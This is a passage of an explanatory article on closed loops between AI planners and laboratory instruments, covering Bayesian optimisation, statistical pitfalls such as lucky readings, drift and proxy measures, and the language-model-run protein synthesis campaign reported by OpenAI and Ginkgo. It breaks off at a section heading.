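# AI-designed experiments and the risks of closed loops between models and laboratory instruments

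## What a closed experimental loop is and where people stood in it

A closed experimental loop is a cycle in which software, rather than a person, uses the measurements from one experiment to choose the next. Machines carry out each experiment, instruments measure the outcome, and the results go back to the software. A self-driving laboratory is a set of automated equipment that works this way. Researchers have built such laboratories to search for drugs, catalysts, proteins and new materials.

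The experimental cycle is older than the machines that now automate it. Chemists call it design-make-test-analyse: they design a molecule or a set of conditions, make the product, test it, analyse the result, and use what they learned in the next design. Synthetic biologists call much the same cycle design-build-test-learn. In an ordinary laboratory, a person uses the analysis to design the next experiment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a chemistry laboratory where a language model does this instead. When software does it, nobody has to look at one result before the next experiment begins.

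### One turn of the loop

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) breaks the cycle into steps. In a made-up example that illustrates each step, a chemist wants more dye from a reaction that joins two colourless starting materials. She can vary the temperature, the reaction time and the ratio of the two materials.

1. The loop starts from a state of knowledge: a table of, say, ten finished experiments, and a surrogate model fitted to them. This is a statistical model that predicts the yield of any untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is.
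2. An acquisition function, the rule that scores untried experiments, ranks the candidates. The winner is 55 °C, 40 minutes, 1.3 parts to 1.
3. Three numbers are not yet instructions. Software translates them into a protocol: which vial, which stock bottles, how many microlitres from each, when the clock starts, how to stop the reaction and how far to dilute the product.
4. A liquid-handling robot fills the vial and a heated shaker runs the reaction.
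5. A spectrophotometer shines light through the diluted sample at a wavelength the dye absorbs, and records how much light the sample took up.
6. Analysis software converts the reading into a yield. Absorbance equals ε × l × c, where c is the concentration of dye, l the length of the light's path through the sample and ε a constant for that dye. With ε at 20,000 litres per mole per centimetre, a 1 cm path and a dilution at which complete reaction would leave 100 micromoles per litre, a perfect run reads 2.0. This one reads 1.24, so the yield is 62%.
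7. The new row goes into the table, the software refits the model, and the loop returns to the second step.

The instrument in this example measures absorbance, not yield. Absorbance is a proxy measure, the quantity the loop measures and optimises in place of what the scientist wants. If some condition produces a by-product of the same colour, the reading goes up and the loop moves towards conditions that produce more by-product.

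### The parts and what passes between them

The planner is the software that chooses the next experiment. It sends out a row of numbers or, where a language model does the planning, a written procedure or code. A scheduler then sets which machine performs each operation and when, so that two samples do not need the same heater at once. A driver between the scheduler and each machine translates general commands, such as "read temperature", into ones the machine can execute. The instruments send back raw readings and status messages (finished, lid open, out of pipette tips), which a database stores along with settings and sample identities. Analysis software takes the raw readings from the database and writes back a yield with an error estimate, which the planner then reads. Engineers call programs that coordinate these parts, such as *ChemOS*, orchestration software.

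King observes that "every arrow in this loop is a potential failure point". His examples include software that wrongly compiles a sound experimental design for the instrument, a robot that issues the right command but fails physically, and a correct statistical analysis of the wrong question. In the dye case, a driver that reads "40" as seconds would produce a tidy record of a reaction that had hardly started.

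Two common protections act at different points in this chain. An interlock is a hardware or software block that stops a dangerous action regardless of the command sent, such as a cut-out that disconnects a heater above a fixed temperature. A digital twin is a simulation of the laboratory where people can test a procedure before running it. It can reveal a collision between two robot arms, provided it models both arms' positions correctly.

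A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that outside users run remotely through software. It need not contain a closed loop. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* points out that cloud laboratories carry out a human operator's instructions, whereas a robot scientist also generates the hypotheses and designs the experiments. In a cloud laboratory, though, the person or program sending the instructions is not in the room.

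### Fixed automation, optimisers and agents

Many laboratory robots, however fast, do not run a closed loop. For example, a machine can fill and read sixty vials of dye overnight, following a grid that a chemist drew up on Friday, and she reads the results on Monday. *The Alchemist, the Scientist, and the Robot*, a review of self-driving polymer laboratories, describes standard automation as following static, predefined protocols.

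An optimiser changes the plan as results arrive. The chemist declares the variables and their ranges, such as a temperature of 20 to 80 °C, and the algorithm chooses points within those ranges. It can choose badly, but it cannot propose a different solvent unless the chemist included solvent as a variable.

An agent, here a language model that plans and acts through software tools, has no such natural limit. Depending on its tools, it may search the literature, suggest the new solvent, write the protocol and rewrite the analysis code. King notes that agents reduce the amount of task-specific software a laboratory needs, but also raise the standard of reliability, since a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) treats "agentic" as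 the name of an architecture and warns against assuming that it improves results. An agent can also call an optimiser as one of its tools, so the categories overlap.

### From Adam and Eve to agents

King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Adam, a "Robot Scientist" that King's group commissioned at the end of 2005, was the first machine to complete the whole cycle and find something new. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes it in detail.

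Adam worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew of certain enzymes in yeast without knowing which genes encoded them. Adam looked up the genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and treated the matches as candidates. It then grew yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene alongside normal yeast, with and without selected nutrients. Plate readers measured how cloudy each well became (its optical density) as a proxy for growth, and software smoothed the curves and tested the differences statistically. Four computers controlled the robotics, and a server held everything else, including the model of yeast metabolism and the planning code.

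Of the 20 hypotheses Adam formed about 13 enzymes, it confirmed 12. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a recent review, states that manual experiments later confirmed Adam's conclusions. But Adam's builders reported that people checked only three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

Eve, Adam's successor, screened compounds for drug discovery. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes its three modes. Eve first tested a random part of its library, then retested the hits at several doses, and finally fitted a model linking chemical structure to activity and used it to pick further compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity or high uncertainty. Only the third mode is a closed loop. Its physical trial was small, with a first screen of 4,800 compounds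 followed by three rounds of 96 chosen ones. People had to start some of the programs by hand between stages because the team had not yet connected every step. Eve's best-known finding, that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite, came from the first two modes, which involve no learning. King nevertheless traces self-driving laboratories to Eve and hypothesis-forming "AI Scientists" to Adam. He led both projects, so he is not a neutral source, but the distinction is useful.

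Laboratories began using language models around 2023 with Coscientist, which combined the models with documentation search, code execution and experimental automation to plan and perform chemistry experiments. Similar agents now run instruments in several laboratories.

### Why laboratories close the loop

Speed is the obvious reason to have a machine plan the experiments, and robots can also work at night. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments and take more than 200,000 observations a day. A typical experiment lasted four days, so a person planning each one from the last would have had to read many overlapping curves.

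The evidence on cost is more mixed. Williams and colleagues ran a simulation on Eve's stored screening results, using an economic model that counted the cost of compounds, missed hits and learning cycles. For the malaria target they use as an example, the cheapest policy was to test between a third and a half of the library and let the algorithm choose which part. Five years earlier, Sparkes and colleagues had written that they would not call their robots cost-effective compared with human scientists, given the purchase price and maintenance. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, cite reduced use of materials as another reason to close the loop.

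A machine that plans and runs an experiment handles data the same way every time and can log every setting as it goes. The people who built Adam recorded its work as a tree of more than 10,000 linked elements, ten levels deep. But a log holds only commands and readings, so a hairline crack in a plate appears in it only if a sensor reacts to the crack.

### Five places where a person used to step in

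Much of what people contributed to the old cycle never appeared in a protocol. These unwritten contributions came at five points, often from the same person in a single afternoon.

A person set the goal and, in doing so, rejected targets that were easy to measure but not worth pursuing. The dye chemist knows, without writing it down, that she wants a product she can purify and sell, so she would reject a brown sludge even at 90% yield. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automating the practice of science* that setting goals is difficult to automate because some scientific goals are hard to state as a well-defined objective, and because judgements about what society needs keep shifting. People still set the goals in almost every closed loop. With Eve, people built the assays and defined the problem, which Williams and colleagues describe as the extent of human intellectual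 effort.

When researchers approved each experiment's design, they could stop one that was unsafe, impossible or uninformative, such as one that heated a sealed vial past its solvent's boiling point, called for more reagent than the lab had, or used a plate with no control wells. In a closed loop, they approve a group of experiments at once. A researcher in the *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* laboratory approves a campaign, which is a series of experiments towards one stated objective within a set budget, and the agent then selects measurements inside those limits. Because she doesn't review each experiment, she may miss a bad combination of settings that are harmless individually.

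People watching the run caught physical problems. Sparkes and colleagues conceded that flawed plasticware, faulty instruments and misplaced plates were easier for a human to notice and fix, and they hoped that better hardware would reduce these problems. Sixteen years later, *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) still lists misaligned robots and malfunctioning hardware among the ordinary disruptions in a working laboratory.

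Accepting the data meant deciding whether each reading was good enough to use. A yeast biologist can recognise bacterial contamination from the shape of a growth curve, or a stray yeast strain from an unusually long lag before growth. Adam's software handled noise and gaps by comparing replicates, but its builders listed automatic recognition of such curves as future work. This check matters more in a closed loop because the model trains on the bad reading and then uses what it learned to choose the next experiments. Musslick and colleagues warn of errors that compound until someone corrects the system or switches it off. People also introduced bias at this step, because experimenters' expectations influence what they record. Musslick and colleagues cite automated studies of newborn chicks that overturned earlier evidence of statistical learning.

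The last point where people stood in the loop was interpreting the result, and Adam provides the best example of what can be missed there. It concluded that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and its experiments with 11 nutrients agreed. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase, a kind of protein that regulates metabolism more widely, and that could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model of metabolism contained no kinase control, so it could not consider this explanation. Seeing the problem took someone who knew about kinases, and more careful measurement would not have revealed it. Adam's builders left open the possibility that the gene does both jobs.

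These checks also informed one another. A chemist who saw a vial bubbling at eleven o'clock knew to distrust its reading at noon. Software that receives the reading has no record of the bubbling unless someone also thought to install a camera and connect it.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have borrowed the car industry's idea of grading autonomy in numbered levels. King proposes six levels, defined by how much people intervene in the science.

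| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on explicit request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply inputs, interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks; may propose experiments | Select, approve and carry information between steps |
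| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the operating boundaries |
| 4 | Forms its own sub-questions and hypotheses within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

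The dye loop is at level 3, where a person still sets the goal and the outer limits of the design but may have no role at the other points in the loop. King insists that the level measures neither reliability nor risk, which laboratories should report separately.

Scales of laboratory autonomy number their levels differently. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) uses a scale by Beal and Rogers, where self-driving laboratories begin at level 3, as they do on King's. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts them at level 5, "full autonomy", and calls that level an unacceptable operational risk for national facilities that many research groups share. Its example is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders, which it describes as running entirely independently of human supervision. Musslick and colleagues list the same laboratory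 among systems that work only within spaces that researchers laid out, which sounds like level 3 on King's definitions. A safety reviewer can therefore learn very little from a level number alone, and would learn more by asking which of the five points a person still occupies and what that person can see from there.

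## How the loop chooses experiments, and the errors theory predicts

Self-driving laboratories most commonly choose their next experiment by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings of a process that is expensive to test. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's popularity to how few experiments it needs. The method treats the experiment as an unknown function f. Running the experiment under conditions x gives a reading y = f(x) + noise. The goal is to find the x with the highest f(x) without having a formula for f.

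### From a first guess to the next experiment

The method starts with a prior, which is a statement of what results to expect before any data come in. The usual prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe its two ingredients. The prior mean m is the result to expect where there are no data. The kernel sets how closely the results at two different conditions go together. One common kernel is

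k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²)

Here s is how much results vary overall, and l, the length scale, is how far apart two experiments' conditions must be before one result is little help in predicting the other.

Take the dye reaction again, with only the temperature free to vary. The chemist expects a yield of about 50%, give or take 20 points, with a length scale of 10 °C and measurement noise n of 5 points. The first run, at 55 °C, reads 62%. The surrogate model's prediction μ and its uncertainty σ at any other temperature x are then

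μ(x) = m + k(x, 55) × (62 − m) / (s² + n²)

σ²(x) = s² − k(x, 55)² / (s² + n²)

| Temperature | Predicted yield μ | Uncertainty σ |
|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 61.3% | 4.9 points |
| 65 °C | 56.9% | 16.2 points |
| 25 °C | 50.1% | 20.0 points |

At 55 °C the prediction is slightly below the reading, because part of any high reading is probably noise. At 25 °C the first run has almost no effect on the model's estimates. With more results the arithmetic needs matrices, but it works the same way. Software normally estimates s and l from the data. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that these estimates can be poor when there are few data, which makes σ too small or too large.

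The acquisition function turns μ and σ into a score for each untried condition. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) traces one of the most popular, expected improvement, to early work by Mockus and by Jones, Schonlau and Welch. It is the average amount by which a new experiment would beat f\*, the best result so far, counting any result below f\* as zero:

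EI = (μ − f\*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f\*)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose the best result so far is 10, and the loop has two candidates.

- Candidate A has μ = 10.2 and σ = 0.2, so z = 1 and EI = 0.2 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.242 ≈ 0.22.
- Candidate B has μ = 9.5 and σ = 2, so z = −0.25 and EI = −0.5 × 0.401 + 2 × 0.387 ≈ 0.57.

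The loop tries B, even though B's predicted result is worse than the laboratory's current best of 10. A has an 84% chance of beating 10 and B only 40%, but A can beat it only by a little, while B could beat it by more. An older rule, probability of improvement, uses only the chance of beating 10 and would pick A. A third rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of σ to μ and picks the candidate with the highest total.

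The software then refits the model with B's reading. If the reading is 8, the uncertainty around B shrinks and A probably comes next. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a loop of this kind that used the upper confidence bound to search four variables in carbon nanotube growth. It found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments.

It is less clear how much the choice of acquisition rule matters. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) replayed closed loops for a microfluidics laboratory on published data, and no rule did better than picking experiments at random. But the typical search ended within about three to five measurements, so the rules had little time to make a difference.

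### Choosing by reasoning in text

An agent can skip all of this by reading the results so far, reasoning about them in words and writing down the next experiment. It may write that a region "looks uncertain", but it has no σ, so it cannot calculate the sum that put B ahead of A. A laboratory can supply σ by giving the agent a surrogate model as a tool.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose batches of experiments from seven datasets, covering problems such as protein engineering and reaction optimisation. They looked up each result in a table instead of running the experiment. No set-up clearly beat the average statistical method across all the datasets, though the models beat the best statistical method on two of them. Chemical knowledge helped by roughly one batch of experiments on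 average, but the margin of error included zero.

The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet they chose fewer uncertain candidates than any of the statistical methods did and stayed close to experiments already listed in the prompt. Giving them the surrogate model as a tool only partly fixed this. Removing the list of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration, which suggests that the list had discouraged it. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 also kept avoiding the best ligand in one reaction dataset, with or without the tool.

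In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) replaced the true results with shuffled ones and found that their agents did no worse, which suggests the agents were not using the results. Akke and colleagues found the opposite fault, with models changing their beliefs too much after each new result. The disagreement is still open because the two teams used different models and tasks, and Gupta and colleagues measured final performance while Akke and colleagues measured beliefs.

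*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) compared language models with Bayesian optimisation on six reaction datasets. It recommends language models when the choices are categories, such as which ligand to use, and few experiments can be run. It recommends Bayesian optimisation for continuous variables and unfamiliar chemistry. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* also allows for Bayesian methods where calibrated uncertainty is the main concern. Calibrated uncertainty helps oversight because a reviewer can check a stated standard deviation against later results much more easily than they can check a paragraph of reasoning.

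### Lucky readings

Both kinds of planner learn from readings, and statisticians can predict several ways those readings will mislead the planners. The best guide to which of these errors occur in practice is a survey of laboratories that study soft matter, such as gels, polymers and colloids. In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that autonomy fails more often because the loop becomes unreliable in a physical laboratory than because the optimiser is slightly worse than it could be. Their ranking of failures is best read as informed opinion, because they give no counts and some of their citations don't fit (for the importance of constraints in experiments, they cite a paper on gauge transformations in electromagnetism).

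The simplest error can occur even when the equipment works correctly. Suppose a loop tests 100 samples that all have a true yield of 60%, and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest reading will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the laboratory reports a yield of about 65%, and the next person to follow the recipe gets about 60%. Each reading is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces a bias. This is the winner's curse, or "optimizer's curse", which *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006.

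Real samples differ, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a standard formula for the genuine share, s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the independent noise. If both are 2 points, the best of 100 samples measures about 7 points above the average, and half of that lead is luck.

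Replicate measurements reduce this error. Measuring every sample four times halves the noise, so the best of 100 equal samples is only 1.25 of the original standard deviations too high, but this takes 400 measurements instead of 100. Measuring everything once, repeating only the top five samples four times each, and reporting only the repeats adds just 20 measurements to the original 100. However, picking the best of those five brings back a bias of up to about 1.2 points in this example. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for battery electrolytes that tested its five top-ranked formulations in five cells each because nominally identical cells varied so much.

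Hu and Tang measured the effect in software, where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small test. The final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the bias on average, but a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping any version that scored higher. A laboratory that adds confirmation tests should therefore expect a more accurate final measurement, but not necessarily a better product.

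Bayesian optimisation offers some protection, since the surrogate model pulls a lone high reading towards its neighbours. But the standard f\* is the highest raw reading, which can be inflated by luck, and an inflated f\* pushes the loop towards candidates with a small chance of a large improvement. Suppose the sample that read 10 in the earlier example was really worth 9.2. With the predictions for A and B unchanged, A would now score 1.00 and B 0.96, so the loop should have tried A.

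Chen and colleagues describe the closest case to this in real laboratories, where overconfident models repeatedly select experiments that look promising and then fail. Measurement noise is one of the causes, but they don't separate luck from the others, so how much of the failure luck explains is unknown.

### Drift mistaken for progress

Drift is a gradual change in an instrument, reagent or room that alters readings even when the experiment stays the same. If a spectrophotometer's readings rise by 1% a round, the same dye reads 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10 times as high after ten rounds. A loop that used those readings to measure yield would appear to have improved it by 10%, even if it had learned nothing.

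Closing the loop makes drift harder to spot because the settings also change over time. Suppose the early runs were at 50 °C and the later ones at 60 °C. The surrogate model takes temperature as an input but not date, so it attributes any upward drift in the measurements to temperature, and the loop chooses even hotter runs next. In an ordinary study, the chemist could run all the temperatures in random order, and drift would then look like extra noise. A loop can randomize the order within a batch but not across batches, since each batch depends on the results of the one before.

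The loop can repeat a fixed reference experiment at random positions in every batch. If results appear to improve by 10% but the reference has also risen by 10%, the improvement is not real. The references use reagents and machine time, and they add noise. Correcting each reading by a single, equally noisy reference makes the corrected value about 1.4 times as noisy as the original reading. Averaging four references per batch reduces that to about 1.1 times.

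Recalibration takes time. In nanoindentation, where a machine presses a tiny tip into a material to measure its hardness, operators traditionally hold the tip still for about 80 seconds to correct for drift. *Accelerated Materials Discovery through Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization of Real-World Indentation Workflows* (2025) describes a loop that waits 5 seconds by default and 80 only when its estimate of the drift passes a threshold. This saves a lot of time, but drift just below the threshold remains in the data.

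Drift occurs in real loops. Chen and colleagues list ageing reagents, changing room conditions and drifting instruments among the things that quickly degrade a loop's choices. *Automating Experimental Optics with Sample Efficient Machine Learning Methods* (2025) reports drift on a working optics bench, where motors given the same command stopped at different positions and temperature changes shifted the signal, so the error was in the conditions as well as the measurement. Wakabayashi and Otsuka make the same point about furnaces, where the heater's set point is recorded in the table but the sample may be at a quite different temperature.

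Software may be able to correct for drift during a campaign, but this is much less certain. It could, for example, give old results less weight or use a surrogate model in which the response can change over time. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) tested the second option in simulations of an X-ray instrument whose settings drifted steadily, and over 80% of samples stayed within one micron of the target. Wakabayashi and Otsuka say that systematic demonstrations in self-driving materials laboratories are still scarce.

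*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* reports a more hopeful result, but only for constant errors. When every reading was 20% too high or too low, the best loop that kept updating its model still needed only about 3.2 measurements to reach its target. A model that never updated needed 7.3 in one case and 5.8 in the other. The target shifted with the error, and a constant error doesn't change the ranking of experiments the way a reading that rises every round does.

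### Optimising the wrong quantity

A loop can optimise the wrong quantity even with steady instruments and plenty of replicates. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that Bayesian optimisation can only optimise the quantity it receives, and that defining this quantity sometimes matters more than the choice of algorithm. Often software calculates the quantity from a measurement, for example a band gap from an optical spectrum or a purity figure from an X-ray diffraction pattern. If the software misinterprets the pattern, as outside researchers have argued happened at A-Lab, the loop optimises an incorrect figure.

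The arithmetic is the same as for lucky readings. In the dye example, the proxy is the true yield plus an artefact, the colour of any by-product. Suppose the true yield has a standard deviation of 3 points across recipes, and the artefact varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. The proxy then has a standard deviation of 5, and the top-scoring recipe out of 100 will be about 12.5 points above average. About 4.5 points of that lead (9/25) are extra yield, and the other 8 come from the by-product's colour.

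Replicates don't help here, because the by-product is just as colourful the second time. The absolute size of the artefact in the winning recipe grows as the loop tries more recipes. Any remedy has to measure the goal in another way, for instance by separating the product and weighing it. Such tests are usually slow, which is why the laboratory chose a proxy. The practical compromise is to run them on a few leading candidates during the campaign and stop if the two measures diverge.

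Some laboratories have at least checked the final product with a separate measurement. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a loop that grew films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, using an optical measure of defects to guide the experiments. The researchers then imaged the atoms in the finished film with an electron microscope and confirmed that it was the single crystal they wanted, so the proxy worked in that case. Language-model campaigns to improve protein synthesis also depend on a proxy, and only a separate test can show whether the product itself improved.

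Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, argue that a single score doesn't show which part of a laboratory is failing, because a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower it. They propose that laboratories report valid experiments and independently confirmed claims separately. This takes more bookkeeping, but readers could then tell whether a higher score reflects a better material.

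### Experiments that cannot be run

Chen and colleagues list infeasible experiments first among frequent failures. Agents propose mixtures that separate into layers, gels that set too early, liquids that clog the dispenser and settings outside the instrument's range.

A loop that chooses experiments by expected improvement is likely to repeat failed ones if it discards their results. Expected improvement rewards uncertainty, which is highest where there are no data. A mixture that clogs the dispenser returns no reading, so if the software drops the failed run, the model's uncertainty doesn't change and the same region scores just as high in the next round. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that such a loop may propose similar conditions repeatedly.

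One fix is to record a failed run as if it had produced the worst valid result so far. Another is to add a feasibility model, which predicts the chance that an experiment will work, and multiply expected improvement by that chance. If candidate B has a 30% chance of working and candidate A has 95%, B's score falls from 0.57 to 0.17 and A's from 0.22 to 0.21, so the loop now tries A.

In simulations that Wakabayashi and Otsuka report, adding a failure model to the worst-result rule helped the search avoid bad conditions but also made it more conservative, especially where the best conditions lay close to those that failed. That is common in materials science, where the highest temperature a film can survive may also give the best film. In practice, a team using the worst-result rule alone took 35 growth runs to produce films of a magnetic oxide with the highest transport quality reported for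 films of that kind.

The loop's later choices also depend on how each failure is labelled. If a run failed because a camera cable came loose, scoring it as the worst result so far steers the loop away from a recipe that might be excellent. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend recording synthesis failures, measurement failures and emergency stops separately. They also advise against learning known safety limits by trial. Software should remove dangerous settings before the acquisition function scores anything, because a large expected improvement can outweigh a low probability of success and lead the loop to choose a dangerous setting.

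Agents create another version of this problem because they write procedures instead of picking points from a list. Chen and colleagues observe that a plan can sound plausible without being an executable protocol. A feasibility model trained on temperatures and concentrations cannot score a step that nobody has tried.

### Data the loop chose for itself

A loop collects most of its data near conditions that looked good early on and almost none elsewhere, whereas a chemist who tests a grid of conditions gets data from the whole grid. The loop's model may be accurate near those conditions and badly wrong farther away, and tests on the loop's own data will not reveal those errors. Failed runs skew the data further. Xu and colleagues point out that whether a reading is missing can depend on the outcome of the experiment, so the surviving readings are not a fair sample even of the experiments the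 loop ran.

*Human-in-the-loop* (2023), a paper on automated electron microscopy, reports that Bayesian optimisation easily got trapped in local minima, settings that are better than all nearby ones but not the best available. The prior can cause this because predictions far from any data fall back to the prior mean, so a low mean makes every unexplored region look poor. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a remedy that sets the prior mean at random in each round, somewhere between the worst and best results so far. When the mean is high, distant regions look promising and the loop tests them. A team using this method grew high-quality strontium titanate films after 44 runs.

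A simpler approach is to reserve part of the budget for experiments chosen without regard to the model. One spray-coating laboratory cycled through three settings of the upper confidence bound and a fourth mode that filled gaps in the map. Experiments chosen without the model seldom improve on the best result so far, and they use budget that could go to pursuing the best lead, but their data can show where the model is wrong.

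Testing the model on held-back existing data doesn't solve the problem, though it takes even less work. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves this with a deliberately simple example. The treatment can take any value from 0 to 1, and the true response peaks at t₀ and is zero at 1. A model of the wrong shape fits randomly collected data well and passes a test on held-back data, yet its predicted best treatment is 1. If t₀ is 0.9, the model predicts 95% of the best possible outcome at that treatment, but the actual outcome is zero. Hardly any of the data lie near the point the optimiser picks, so the average error can be small even when the error there is huge.

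Confirmation therefore requires a new experiment at the winning condition, preferably with fresh materials and a pass mark written down beforehand. If the laboratory feeds that result back into the loop and keeps searching, the result becomes training data, and the next winning condition needs its own confirmation.

### Small errors over many steps

If each step of a procedure works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 100 steps all work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each step to fail no more than about once in 1,950 attempts. The 99% is an illustration, and real failures are seldom independent. A blocked pipette, for example, can ruin thirty steps in a row. At the same average failure rate, clustered failures like this affect fewer campaigns than independent ones would, but do more damage to each campaign they affect.

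Checking each step can reduce these failures. If a check catches nine failures in ten and the machine can repeat the step, the rate of uncaught failures falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises to about 90%. But each check takes time, and some steps cannot be repeated. For example, adding the wrong acid uses up the sample even if the robot detects the error.

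A long campaign can tolerate some failed steps. If each of an experiment's ten steps works 99% of the time, about ten of every 100 results will be bad. The effect of a bad result depends on the direction of the error. If the robot misses a reagent and the result reads too low, the loop wastes one experiment and may neglect the region around it. A result that reads too high, for example because a dilution failed and left the dye too strong, becomes the new f\*, and the loop runs its next experiments around it.

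Chen and colleagues don't give failure rates per step, but they say that many working laboratories still need human help to recover from cascaded failures. The hard part is finding the first bad row of data. By the time anyone suspects a problem, the loop may have chosen dozens of experiments because of that row, and each may have run perfectly.

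## Reports from laboratories run by language models

Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, used a GPT-4 "Planner" to break a synthesis goal into smaller tasks and send commands to cloud laboratories and liquid handlers, according to *AutoLabs*, a paper about a later system. By 2026, developers were reporting campaigns with thousands of experiments or machine operations. The most detailed report comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a cloud laboratory in Boston.

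### A search for cheaper protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the lysate, the liquid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, buffers, amino acids and a source of energy. The ingredients interact, so it is hard to predict whether a small change to the mixture will help.

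In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for mixtures that make protein at the lowest cost per gram. This is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by its titer (grams of protein per litre). The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can estimate the titer from the brightness of a well.

GPT-5 designed experiments as whole plates of 384 wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, filling 312 wells. Another 48 wells held purified protein of known concentration to calibrate the plate reader, and the remaining 24 held positive and negative controls. Each well held 20 microlitres. Lysate, DNA and a base buffer took up 9 of these, and GPT-5 could fill the other 11 from a list of reagents.

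GPT-5 wrote each design as a structured file. Schema validation built with the Python library Pydantic accepted the file only if the layout, replicates, reagents and volumes met the laboratory's rules. Other software turned accepted files into machine instructions. Robots then mixed the reactions, usually incubated them for 20 hours at 30 °C, and measured their fluorescence. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments.

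In the early steps, GPT-5 received a file of protein titers. It did not receive raw fluorescence, control results, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors or actual incubation times until Step 3. When the laboratory was busy, some plates incubated for up to 30 hours, and others went into a shaking incubator for 6 hours. Before Step 3, GPT-5 therefore had little means of telling a good mixture from one that had reacted for longer.

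### Six steps and two sets of totals

| Step | Plates | Mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no data or example mixtures |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the Step 0 results |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, a computer, analysis software, fuller data and the benchmark paper; staff changed the DNA and lysate |
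| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric written by experts scored GPT-5's reasoning |

The plates for these six steps add up to 480. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 unique mixtures for the six steps, although their counts for the individual steps add up to only 28,008. For the whole project, they report over 580 plates, 36,000 mixtures and almost 150,000 data points in six months. They don't explain in the main text what they tested on the extra hundred or so plates.

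Press accounts and the companies' own publicity mostly use the larger totals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) assigns all 580 plates to the six rounds, and Scientific American assigns all 36,000 mixtures to the two months that Steps 3 to 5 took. This matters for the error rate because Smith and colleagues calculated it from the 480 plates.

### Two flawed plates in 480

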